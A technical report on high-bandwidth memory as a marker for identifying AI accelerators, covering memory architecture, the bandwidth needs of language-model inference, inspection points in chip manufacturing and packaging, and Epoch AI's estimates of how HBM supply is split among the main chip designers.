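# High-bandwidth memory as a sign that a chip is an AI accelerator

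## What high-bandwidth memory is and why AI chips use it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is memory built as a stack of thin chips that sits beside a processor in the same package. It costs more than ordinary memory, but a processor can read from it many times faster. Almost every leading AI accelerator uses it. In this report, an AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built mainly to train or run neural networks, including data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) that their makers also sell for scientific computing.

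Governments have taken an interest in HBM because it and AI chips so often go together. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. US rules also use the presence of HBM to help identify finished AI chips, and some proposals for international agreements would do the same. HBM serves in these cases as a marker, a physical feature that can be checked during manufacture and that suggests a chip is an AI accelerator. How reliable this marker is depends a lot on why designers put HBM on chips.

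### How a stack works

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the main working memory of nearly all computers. It stores each bit as a small electric charge in its own cell on a piece of silicon called a die. The charge leaks, so the memory must keep refreshing its cells. A processor die has room for only a little memory, so most data sits in DRAM on other dies until the processor fetches it. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from or write to memory each second, measured in gigabytes or terabytes per second (GB/s or TB/s).

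In an ordinary server, the DRAM dies sit on a memory module, a small plug-in board some centimetres from the processor. To make HBM, a manufacturer stacks DRAM dies on a base die, which passes signals between them and the processor. The signals travel vertically through metal-filled holes in the silicon, called through-silicon vias, and tiny solder bumps join each die to the next. The finished unit, called a stack, sits next to the processor on an interposer, a thin layer with much denser wiring than a circuit board allows.

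That density matters because HBM gets its speed from having many wires. *Highlights of the High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard* (O'Connor, 2014) describes a stack with eight independent channels, each with 128 data lines and 65 other lines for commands, clocks and checks. Each stack therefore has 1,544 signal connections, 1,024 of which carry data. An ordinary memory module has 64 data lines.

A memory device's bandwidth is the number of data lines times the bits per second on each line, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares two products that both run at 6.4 gigabits per second per line. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, delivers 1,638 GB/s, while a module of DDR5, the current standard for servers, delivers 51 GB/s. The difference comes from the number of lines, since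 the stack has 2,048, which is 32 times as many as the module.

The stack draws more power than the module, about 40 watts against 12, but it moves roughly 41 GB/s per watt, compared with 4 for the module. This is mainly because its data travels a shorter distance. To send a bit, a circuit has to charge or discharge a wire, and a long wire takes more energy than a short one. Wires across a circuit board also need stronger driver circuits to keep the signal readable at the far end. O'Connor put the energy needed to move one bit at about 6 to 7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for HBM and 18 to 22 for GDDR5, the graphics memory of the time. At 512 GB/s, that is 25 to 29 watts for HBM and 74 to 90 for GDDR5.

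AMD, the American chip designer that began work on HBM, measured a similar advantage on its own hardware. *AMD's Next Generation GPU and High Bandwidth Memory Architecture* (Macri, 2015) reports 10.66 GB/s per watt for a GDDR5 card. Its chart shows 42.6 GB/s per watt for HBM, but the footnote describing the measurement gives "35+", which is still more than three times the GDDR5 figure.

HBM's largest drawback is its price. Ma and Patterson found that the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the older DDR4 fell to about half its 2022 price over a similar period. They attribute the increase to the difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks. All memory prices then jumped in 2026. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of what the four leading US designers of AI chips spent on components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*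 (2026). A designer whose chip doesn't need the extra bandwidth has little reason to pay for it. This is the economic case for treating HBM as a marker of AI accelerators, and it would weaken if HBM became cheap.

### From game graphics to AI

HBM was developed for graphics cards, not AI. According to Macri, AMD and its partners worked on die stacking for eight and a half years because AMD expected GDDR5 to take up too much of a graphics card's power budget. AMD's partner SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, produced the first HBM chip in December 2013, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). The first product to use HBM was AMD's 2015 Fiji graphics chip, which went into Radeon R9 Fury cards for video games. Fiji had four HBM stacks totaling 4 GB and a memory bandwidth of 512 GB/s, compared with 320 GB/s for the previous card. AMD advertised the cards' frame rates and their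 fit in small computer cases.

Nvidia, now the largest maker of AI accelerators, followed in April 2016 with the Tesla P100. AIwire (2016) reported that it was the first product to use HBM2, the second generation of high-bandwidth memory. It had 16 GB of memory at 732 GB/s. Nvidia called it the world's first accelerator built for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. But Nvidia's datasheet compared its speed on one neural network and several scientific programs, including simulations of materials, weather and the early universe. The P100 was both an AI accelerator and a scientific computing chip, as are many of its successors, so the definition of an AI accelerator has to include GPUs that scientists also buy.

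The table below lists the generations since then. The widths, peak bandwidths and maximum capacities come from Ma and Patterson, who date each generation by its introduction (2013 for the first). The last column instead gives the year a chip first used each generation. Typical capacities are those of stacks in actual products and are usually well below the maximum.

| Generation | Interface width (bits) | Peak bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Typical capacity per stack (GB) | Maximum capacity (GB) | First year of use |
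|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 1,024 | 128 | 1 | 4 | 2015 (AMD Fiji) |
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 307 | 4–8 | 8 | 2016 (Nvidia P100) |
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 461 | 16 | 24 | 2020 (Nvidia A100, 80 GB version) |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 819 | 16 | 24 | 2022 (Nvidia H100) |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 1,254 | 24–36 | 48 | 2024 (Nvidia H200) |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 36 | 64 | 2026 (Nvidia Rubin) |

Through HBM3E, the number of lines stayed the same, and memory makers gained speed by raising the data rate of each line from 1 to as much as 9.8 gigabits per second. HBM4 instead doubles the number of lines. Its standard, which the industry standards body JEDEC published in April 2025, specifies up to 8 gigabits per second per line.

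Some products exceed the standard's bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has eight HBM4 stacks, and Nvidia now states its bandwidth as 19.2 TB/s, down from 22 TB/s, as reported in PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. That is 2.4 TB/s per stack, compared with 2 TB/s in the standard. The total is 26 times the bandwidth of the P100 ten years earlier. HBM4 is already in volume use. Nvidia ships more than 1,000 racks of Rubin systems a month, with 72 GPUs in a standard rack, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

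### Why language models need the bandwidth

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce each token, the chip has to run through the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. They are far too many to stay on the processor die, so for every token the chip reads them from memory again. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, turn this into a simple upper limit for a single user:

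tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 140 GB. It just fits in the 141 GB of HBM3E on Nvidia's H200, which has a bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s. The chip must read all the weights to produce each token, which takes 29 milliseconds at that rate, so it can produce at most 34 tokens per second for one user.

The arithmetic takes almost no time by comparison. Each weight needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of 140 billion operations. The H200 can do roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so this takes about 0.14 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units are idle for the other 99.5% of the time because the data hasn't arrived. Doubling the chip's bandwidth could therefore raise its speed to 68 tokens per second, while doubling its arithmetic speed would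 leave it at 34.

When the same chip reads a 2,000-token prompt instead of writing an answer, it has all the tokens at the start, so it can process them together and use each weight 2,000 times after fetching it once. Reading the weights still takes 29 milliseconds, but the arithmetic grows to 280 trillion operations and takes about 280 milliseconds. The arithmetic is now the limit, so faster memory would hardly help. On these figures, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long when the chip processes about 200 tokens at once.

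A language model reads the prompt in a phase called prefill and writes the answer in a phase called decode. In Qwen3, a Chinese family of language models, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025). Ma and Patterson point out that training resembles prefill because it also processes many tokens at once and is often limited by the speed of arithmetic. The same GPUs both train and run language models, so they need fast memory even if training alone might get by with something cheaper. Ma and Patterson write that nobody had yet designed a GPU, or one of Google's similar TPU chips, solely for running language models.

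The limit of 34 tokens per second depends on several assumptions. Storing each weight in 4 bits shrinks the model to 35 GB and raises the limit to 137 tokens per second. Long conversations lower it because the chip must also reread the key-value cache, the data it has stored about the earlier text. Patel and Singh put this cache at 43 GB for a 70-billion-weight model of the Llama 3 type and a text of 128,000 tokens. Adding this to the 35 GB of weights lowers the limit to about 62 tokens per second.

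Operators can also serve many users together, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. This helps a lot but doesn't fully solve the memory problem, because each user brings a separate cache. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) calculates that with 32 simultaneous users, the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3 still performs only about 42 operations per byte read. The chip in the paper's model, which resembles Nvidia's Blackwell generation, would need about 560 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully busy.

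Spreading a model over several chips combines their bandwidths, but speed grows more slowly than the number of chips because they lose time coordinating with one another. In the same calculations, one user of the 405-billion-weight model gets 86 tokens per second from eight chips and 776 from 128 chips, which is nine times the speed from sixteen times the hardware.

A small model on a fast chip can be memory-bound without using the chip's full memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion weights with a single user, and Nvidia's H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the slower L4 reached about 81%. The study attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the server's CPU takes to launch each small piece of work. A robot or a single camera running a small model may therefore gain much less from HBM than the formula predicts. This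 fixed delay per step should matter less for a large model, which spends far longer reading its weights.

The arithmetic speed of AI chips has also grown faster than their memory bandwidth. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. Patel and Singh find the same trend in recent AI chips, with arithmetic speed growing about sevenfold and bandwidth about fourfold from the A100 to the B200. According to AI Frontiers, every major maker of AI chips now uses HBM, including Huawei in China.

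### Two ways for the marker to fail

HBM speeds up any program that does little arithmetic on a lot of data, whether or not the program involves neural networks. A designer may therefore put HBM in a chip that is not an AI accelerator. Such a chip is a false positive, as Fiji, a chip for video games, was.

Checking for HBM can also produce false negatives, because some AI accelerators lack it. Language models need bandwidth, but a designer can sometimes provide it without HBM. Patel and Singh give the example of the American company Groq, whose chip stores data in memory on the processor die. That memory delivers about 80 TB/s but holds only a few hundred megabytes.

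Anyone who wants to use HBM as a marker therefore has two separate questions to answer:

- How many of the chips with HBM are AI accelerators?
- How many AI accelerators have HBM?

Most chips with HBM could be AI accelerators even if many accelerators don't use HBM. Suppose, with invented numbers, that factories make 1,000 chips with HBM in a month, 950 of them AI accelerators, and another 400 accelerators without it. An inspector who counts every chip with HBM as an accelerator will be right about 95% of those chips but will miss 400 of the 1,350 accelerators, or about 30%. False positives burden companies that make other products, and false negatives could let someone build up AI computing power unnoticed.

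## How the memory is attached in manufacture and what an inspector can observe

Different companies make the processor and the memory of an AI accelerator, and a packaging plant joins them only late in production. Before then, an inspector can find signs that a designer plans to use HBM, but not the memory itself. Nvidia's H100 is a good example because Nvidia and outside analysts have described it in detail, and because its package has six places for memory stacks although the common versions use only five.

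### The design file and the bare wafer

A chip's designer sends the manufacturer a layout file, which gives the shape and position of every feature in every layer of the die. Nvidia sent the H100's file to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. The file includes the memory interfaces (PHYs), the circuit blocks that exchange signals with the memory stacks. Designers place these blocks along the edges of the die to keep the wires to the memory short. Next to them are the memory controllers, which schedule reads and writes. Nvidia (2022) lists twelve 512-bit controllers on the full H100 die, or two for each of six stacks.

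An HBM interface is hard to confuse with one for ordinary memory because it has many more connections. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), the HBM2-era edition of the standard, specifies a field of solder bumps under each stack, measuring about 3.2 by 6 millimetres. Each bump is 25 micrometres wide, and the closest ones are 55 micrometres apart, centre to centre. The standard fixes only the stack's side of the connection, but the processor needs a matching contact for every signal, so an inspector with the processor's layout file could count the HBM interfaces before the factory made any chips. However, designers guard these files closely, and the inspector would also need proof that the factory was using the file it had handed over.

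A finished wafer can provide that proof. Its connection pads are visible under a microscope. The circuits lie beneath many layers of wiring, so an analyst who wants to photograph them usually has to strip those layers from a sample die. This destroys the die, but a wafer holds dozens of them.

Even a perfect photograph of a bare die shows only that the die can use HBM, because the wafer carries no memory. The H100 die works with either HBM3 or the older HBM2E. *NVIDIA Announces H100 NVL* (Smith, 2023) lists a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s for the server module, which uses HBM3, and 2 TB/s for the plug-in card, which uses HBM2E. An inspector could not tell from the bare die which of these two products it would become.

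Wafers can also be stored for a long time before memory is attached. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes how Nvidia ordered large numbers of H100 wafers well before it could turn them into chips. TSMC kept the nearly finished wafers in storage, known as a die bank, until enough packaging capacity was available. Counting such wafers gives an upper limit on the number of chips that can be made from them, but it doesn't show when those chips will be finished.

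The interface may also become harder to recognise. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a custom form of HBM called NVHBM, which moves the memory controller from the processor into the base die of the stack. This makes the interface on the processor narrower, and Nvidia expects the interface and its supporting circuits to take up as much as 67% less area than with standard HBM4E. Amazon's Trainium4 accelerator is due to be the first to use NVHBM, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack*, and Nvidia plans to use the same technology in its own future GPUs. An inspector who knew only the standard interface might overlook the new one. However, the stacks could become more informative, because a stack with Nvidia's controller is probably of little use to a chip that Nvidia's technology doesn't support.

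### Delivery of the stacks

The memory maker assembles and tests each stack before shipping it. The buyer's delivery records can show the maker, product, quantity and date. Packaging cannot begin until the HBM is available, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, so these records are useful early evidence. They prove that memory reached a company or plant, but not which chips it went into.

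Some HBM is held in inventory before it is attached to a processor. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of the company's inventory to GPUs. Its central assumption is that HBM makes up half of the GPU-related raw materials, which would be roughly $1.4 billion of memory. That share is uncertain, with a range of 30% to 70%, but even 30% would be roughly $850 million.

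In the 2015 standard, stacks of two, four and eight memory dies all have a typical height of 720 micrometres. An inspector therefore can't work out the capacity by measuring the stack and has to rely on its markings, an X-ray or an electronic reading.

### Joining processor and memory

TSMC attaches HBM with a method called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is named for the order of its steps. TSMC first makes a wafer of interposers, which carry the wiring between the dies. Machines place processors and HBM stacks side by side on this wafer and solder them to it through thousands of tiny bumps. TSMC then cuts the wafer into units and mounts each one on a substrate, a small board that connects the package to the rest of the server.

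An inspector can first see the memory stacks on the chip at this stage. Epoch AI's calculations use a standard stack size of 11 by 11 millimetres, so the six positions on an H100 cover 726 square millimetres, compared with 814 for the processor. A person or a camera on the production line can easily count them before the lid goes on.

The original method, CoWoS-S, uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer. Patel and colleagues put its thickness at only 100 micrometres, which makes large interposers fragile. Chipmaking machines can print at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, an area called a reticle. The H100's processor nearly fills that area, so TSMC has to print the interposer in several adjoining exposures to make room for the memory. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of organic material, which are cheaper but hold less dense wiring. CoWoS-L also uses organic layers, but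 embeds small silicon bridges in them where the dies need the densest wiring. Nvidia adopted CoWoS-L for Blackwell, the generation after the H100's.

Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) uses small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate instead of a full-size interposer. Each bridge connects the facing edges of two neighbouring dies. The newer EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridge, as SemiAnalysis explains. Because the bridges are buried, an inspector looking from above sees a processor with memory blocks around it, much as with CoWoS. Inspectors would miss these chips if they only tracked interposer shipments, but would catch them by checking for HBM.

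In 2023, TSMC's method was the only one of its kind in high-volume use, according to Patel and colleagues. That is changing quickly:

- In June 2026, James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, reported that SK Hynix was testing EMIB with its HBM. The three million chips in the title are for 2028.
- In August, Liu (2026), in *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification*, described Google's use of EMIB for its TPU as confirmed.
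- In November, Microsoft became the first customer to commit to EMIB publicly, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*.
- In December, Intel announced the first production batches of a package about 120 millimetres on each side. It had also validated HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for packages of this class, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026).

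Inspecting TSMC alone would mean covering ten advanced packaging facilities, by TrendForce's count. An inspection scheme would now also need access to Intel's plants, and probably to those of Samsung and the independent packaging houses (OSATs), which have similar methods.

### Looking inside a finished package

After bonding, the plant fills the gaps around the dies and may cover them with a lid, but X-rays can still reveal what is inside. Metal absorbs X-rays more strongly than silicon, so a real stack should show columns of vias and layers of solder bumps, while a plain block of silicon should look nearly empty. The method leaves the chip intact, so an inspector could use it on many packages, but it does not show whether the memory works.

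To learn more, an analyst has to take a package apart. TechInsights, which does this commercially, removed a Micron HBM3E stack from an Nvidia B300 accelerator. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes how the company's analysts used X-rays, cut through the stack, examined it with an electron microscope and removed its layers one at a time. In Nvidia's earlier B200, TechInsights (2025) found eight HBM3E stacks and identified SK Hynix as their maker. Semiconductor Digest reported that each stack has eight memory dies above a separate base die. Together, the eight stacks contain 64 memory dies and hold 192 GB, or 3 GB per die.

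Markings on the silicon can identify the exact part. TechInsights' *Samsung K4C8E1K6MX 2nd Gen. 8 Gb HBM2 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* documents a Samsung die from inside an Nvidia A100. But each teardown describes only one package, and another unit of the same product may contain another maker's memory because Nvidia buys HBM from all three makers.

### The identification register

A working stack can also identify itself electronically. HBM has a slow serial test port based on a standard called IEEE 1500, and Cadence, which makes software for chip designers, notes that it has been part of every generation from the first through HBM3. Engineers use the port to find faulty connections, repair them and read the stack's temperature. It also gives access to a register named DEVICE_ID. In JEDEC's 2015 standard, the register has 82 bits, and they include:

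- the maker, with the code 0001 for Samsung, 0110 for SK Hynix and 1111 for Micron
- the year and week of manufacture, and a code for the plant that each maker defines for itself
- a 34-bit serial number unique to the device, which allows for about 17 billion different numbers
- the memory density, from 1 to 32 gigabits
- which of the stack's eight channels are present and working
- whether the stack has eight memory dies or only two or four.

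A stack with maker code 0110, year code 00000100 and week code 00110100 would come from SK Hynix in week 52 of 2015, since the years count up from 2011. The density figure appears to apply to one channel, because the standard gives the same range of 1 to 32 gigabits for channel density. An inspector would multiply it by the number of channels to get the stack's capacity, so eight channels of 8 gigabits make 64 gigabits, or 8 GB. These codes come from the 2015 edition of the standard, so an inspector looking at HBM3 or HBM4 should use the register table for that generation.

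A tester can read the stack's device ID quickly, without first completing the stack's normal start-up sequence. It powers up the stack, releases the main reset signal and waits at least 500 microseconds. It then switches on the test port, sends the DEVICE_ID instruction and shifts the bits out one at a time. In a finished package, however, the port's wires usually run to the processor, so an inspector would need the chip designer's help.

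That dependence matters because the register contains no digital signature, so someone who controlled the electronics between the stack and the inspector could supply a copied answer. The register also has no field for the processor, so the reading cannot by itself prove which chip a stack belongs to. The port's connection test helps because it sends signals across the wires between the stack and the processor. An inspector could also compare the serial numbers with the memory maker's records, which the chip's owner would find harder to alter.

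The register can also identify stacks that work only in part. The 2015 standard permits devices with fewer than eight channels but requires all the solder bumps to be present, so a partly working stack looks the same from below as a complete one.

The table lists the evidence available at each stage.

| Stage | Method | What an inspector can see | What it proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
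| Design | Layout file | Number and position of HBM interfaces | The designer planned for HBM | Whether the factory uses this file |
| Wafer fabrication | Microscope, photographs of a stripped sample die | HBM interfaces on real silicon | The die can use HBM | Whether it will get any memory, and which type |
| Stack delivery | Delivery records, markings | Maker, product, quantity, date | HBM has reached the buyer or plant | Which chips will receive it |
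| Placement and bonding | Direct view or camera | Blocks beside each processor | The package has parts that look like HBM | Dummy blocks, faulty stacks |
| Finished package | X-ray | Metal connections inside each block | Which blocks are real stacks | Whether the stacks are active |
| Finished package | Taking a sample apart | Dies per stack, markings, maker | The contents of that package | The contents of every other package |
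| Final test | Electrical test, identification register | Working capacity, maker, date, serial number | The memory works | Inactive stacks, copied answers |

### Six positions and five active stacks on the H100

A photograph of an H100 package shows six blocks of equal size around the processor, but Nvidia's specification for the 80 GB version lists five memory stacks and ten memory controllers, compared with six and twelve on the full design. The five stacks hold 16 GB each, which gives the 80 GB that software detects. An inspector who assumed that all six blocks were 16 GB stacks would overestimate the memory at 96 GB.

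Accounts of the sixth block differ. Smith writes that every H100 package has six real stacks and that Nvidia turns one off to increase the share of usable chips. If a package needs only five good stacks, Nvidia can still sell it when the sixth is defective. Patel and colleagues describe the sixth block as a dummy, plain silicon that supports the package mechanically. A dummy is more plausible for most units, because HBM was expensive and in short supply in 2023, and a real sixth stack in every package would have wasted a sixth of it. Nvidia could still have used both approaches, for example by selling a six-stack package as an 80 GB chip when one stack failed.

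An X-ray and an electrical test together could show whether the sixth block in a given unit is a dummy, a working stack or a dead one. If the block doesn't respond through the test port and the X-ray shows no vias, it is a dummy. If it has vias but software can't use it, it is a real stack that is faulty or switched off. Both tests are needed because the electrical test can't distinguish a dummy from a dead stack, and the X-ray can't distinguish a dead stack from a working one, which has the same internal structure.

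Nvidia also sells the H100 NVL, which has all six stacks active. Each of its two GPUs offers 94 GB of the full 96. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA H100 NVL for High-End AI Inference Launched* suggests that 14 of the sixth stack's 16 GB are available, and Smith suspects that Nvidia holds some memory back to tolerate bad cells. The memory on the older A100 also varied. According to Lockwood, the Alps supercomputer in Switzerland has A100s with 96 GB instead of the standard 80, which would fit six active stacks of 16 GB.

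Whether the sixth block on an H100 is a real stack or a dummy matters for measuring bandwidth and counting stacks, but not for identifying whether the chip has HBM, since five stacks are as clear a sign as six. A million H100s would contain five million stacks if the sixth block is always a dummy and six million if it is always real.

### Packaging times and failed packages

Epoch AI assumes that a finished processor wafer leaves the factory about 10 weeks (range 8 to 14) before the resulting accelerator ships. Workers first test the wafer and cut it into dies, which takes 1 to 4 weeks. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about 8 more weeks (range 6 to 10). These estimates come from industry sources, and times vary with the product and the backlog.

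These timings imply that an inspector at a packaging plant has roughly two months between the arrival of the memory and the departure of the chip. Epoch AI also uses them to estimate that 55% to 82% of Nvidia's unfinished stock has reached packaging, with a central estimate of 70%. A surprise inspection of every site might therefore find that 30% of unfinished GPUs were still bare dies, with no HBM to detect.

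Epoch AI puts the yield of CoWoS-S packaging at 95–99%. The yield of CoWoS-L was lower at first but improved after a change to one of its printing masks in late 2024. By May 2026, TSMC was reporting yields above 98% for packages 5.5 times the reticle size, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

Hess (2026) reported in *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* that yields for Intel's EMIB-T had reached 90% by August. The two figures are not directly comparable. The analyst Kuo (2026) had cautioned in May, in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*, that the 90% came from technology validation while EMIB-T was still in development. Yields in volume production could be higher or lower.

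When a package fails, the plant throws away the processor and all its memory, because it cannot remove the memory stacks in reusable condition. Thousands of tiny solder joints, surrounded by hardened filler, hold the stacks in place. The memory is usually the larger loss, since it makes up most of the cost of a current accelerator's components.

A single bad part can therefore waste many good ones, so makers test processors and stacks before joining them. If 1% of stacks were faulty and nobody tested them, about 8% of packages with eight stacks would contain at least one bad stack. According to TrendForce, TSMC plans a package with around 20 stacks for 2028. At the same fault rate, about 18% of those packages would contain at least one bad stack.

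HBM's design also allows some repairs after bonding. In the 2015 standard, each channel has ten spare connections, eight for data and two for commands. If the test port reveals a broken joint, the stack can send the signal through a spare connection, and the package remains usable.

The memory lost in the remaining failures adds to the number of stacks a plant needs:

stacks needed = good chips × stacks per chip ÷ packaging yield

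A plant with a 98% yield needs about 816,000 stacks to produce 100,000 good accelerators with eight stacks each. With a 90% yield, it needs about 889,000. A plant that achieved 98% but reported 90% could write off the difference of about 73,000 stacks as scrap and use them to make about 9,000 more accelerators. To rule this out, an inspector would have to count the scrapped packages as well as the finished ones.

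## What share of high-bandwidth memory goes into AI accelerators

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, measured by value, for their AI accelerators. It puts their share at about 66% in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Other companies also make AI accelerators with HBM, so the total share going to AI is probably higher.

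No company publishes these shares. Memory makers don't consistently report HBM revenue separately, and chip designers report revenue for whole divisions rather than for each accelerator. Epoch AI therefore estimates both how much HBM the four designers use and how much the memory makers supply.

### Estimating use from chip sales

Epoch AI starts with the number of accelerators of each type that a designer sold in a quarter, which it works out largely from revenue and estimated selling prices. It then converts the chips into dollars of HBM:

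HBM use = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB of HBM. At an assumed price of $12 per gigabyte, the memory in 100,000 of these chips costs about $346 million. If 5% of packages fail and the plant scraps their memory, Nvidia needs about $364 million of HBM to produce 100,000 working chips.

Memory enters the packaging plant about eight weeks before the designer sells the finished chip. Epoch AI therefore assigns two-thirds of the memory to the quarter before the sale and the rest to the quarter of the sale. If a designer sells 300,000 chips between April and June, the memory for 200,000 of them counts towards January to March.

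Sales figures exclude chips that a designer has built but not sold. In April 2025, new US restrictions left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20 chips, which it had made for China. Nvidia also held about 700,000 H200s at the end of that year. Epoch AI's estimate also counts the memory in unsold and unfinished chips, and the HBM that Nvidia and AMD have bought but not yet attached to chips. It therefore treats some memory that is still in storage as used.

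Epoch AI uses a different method for Google and Amazon because outside partners manufacture their chips, and the unfinished stock doesn't appear in the two companies' accounts. It projects how many chips each company will receive in early 2026, since much of the memory in those chips went into packages in late 2025. The estimates are 390,000 chips for Amazon and 441,000 for Google (90% range 261,000 to 628,000). This method leaves out memory the partners have bought for later chips, so it probably understates both companies' use.

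### Estimating supply from memory makers' revenue

For total supply, Epoch AI scales up from a single memory maker:

world HBM market = one maker's HBM revenue ÷ that maker's market share

Micron, for example, reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for its fiscal quarter ending in August 2025. If it had 20% of the market (an invented figure), the whole market would be worth about $10 billion that quarter, compared with about $9.1 billion if it had 22%. The market shares come from the research firm Counterpoint, so any error in them also makes the quarterly totals wrong.

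Epoch AI checks these totals against Micron's estimates of the annual market, about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. The quarterly market grew from $2.5 billion in early 2024 to $7.5 billion at the end of that year, dipped to $6.5 billion, and then reached $11.2 billion in late 2025.

The annual estimates are firmer than the quarterly ones, but they have also changed. Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages* reports that Micron estimated the 2024 market at $16 billion in December 2024, then raised its estimate to about $18 billion the following June. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used $12.1 billion of HBM in 2024, which would be 76% of the market by Micron's earlier estimate, instead of 66%.

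Errors in the assumed memory prices would also distort the share, because Epoch AI uses those prices to calculate the designers' use but takes total supply from revenue. If the assumed prices were 10% too high, the true share for 2025 would be about 82%, not 90%.

### Results for the four designers

The four designers' use of HBM rose from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025, while the whole market about doubled. Most of the increase came from Nvidia, whose share grew from 46% to 69%. Its newer chips carry more memory, with 288 GB on the B300 compared with 80 GB on the common H100. The US export control of December 2024 also sharply reduced sales to China, which left more HBM for American companies.

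TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, has made its own estimates of the 2025 shares, which Epoch AI uses as a check:

| Designer | Epoch AI, share of HBM by value in 2025 | TrendForce, share of HBM by value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| All four | 90% | 95% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 5% |

The estimates agree closely on Nvidia, and both leave little HBM for anyone else. But the remainder is twice as large in Epoch AI's estimate (10%) as in TrendForce's (5%).

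An earlier Epoch AI estimate also found that the four designers used over 90% of HBM in 2025. It handled timing differently, comparing a year of chip sales with the memory supplied from about November 2024 to November 2025. The similar result suggests that the annual share doesn't depend much on the assumed delays. The agreement is weaker evidence on other points because both estimates use the same chip sales data and Micron's market figures.

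The 97% figure for the last quarter of 2025 is much less certain than the annual one. Epoch AI assigns most of Nvidia's year-end stock to that quarter, but Nvidia's financial year ended in late January 2026. Some of the memory in that stock probably went into packages in January, so 97% may be too high.

### What the remainder contains

It would be a mistake to conclude that 10% of HBM went into non-AI chips in 2025. The remainder is simply the estimated supply minus the estimated use by four companies, and it can contain several things:

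- **Other companies' AI chips.** Epoch AI does not track Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei or Cambricon, among others. In October 2025, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) described Meta and Huawei as emerging large buyers of HBM.
- **Stock.** Manufacturing partners may hold HBM for future Google and Amazon chips.
- **Errors in the estimates.** The remainder is small compared with the two large numbers that produce it, so a small error in either can change it a lot.
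- **Non-AI chips.** Some scientific processors, reprogrammable chips and network chips carry HBM. Epoch AI counts only AMD's Instinct accelerators, so HBM in any other AMD product would also fall into the remainder.

Non-AI use could also be more than 10%, because Epoch AI may have overestimated how much HBM the four designers used. To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI ran its calculation 10,000 times with different plausible inputs. In about 5% of the runs for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced. Other buyers therefore probably did get some of that year's HBM, but the amount is uncertain, and the estimate doesn't show how much went to each kind of buyer.

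Some of the remainder was probably also for AI chips. In the last quarter of 2024, the remainder was 36% of supply, or about $2.65 billion. Chinese companies were then stockpiling HBM before the US control took effect at the end of December. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion of HBM to China in December alone, or between half and two-thirds of the quarter's remainder. Much of this memory was probably for AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has four HBM stacks.

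Without the December shipments, the remainder would have been between $0.95 billion and $1.35 billion. In the next quarter, when the control was in force, it was about $0.94 billion, or 15% of supply. This is close to the low end of that range, which supports Epoch AI's explanation.

The December rush can't explain the whole year, however. The four designers' share was between 64% and 68% throughout 2024, so the remainder was already about a third of supply before the last quarter. According to Epoch AI, China was a major buyer all year, which probably accounts for part of the remainder. The 66% figure for 2024 is a poor measure of how much HBM went to AI because it leaves out the Chinese chips.

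### Memory compared with packaging and wafers

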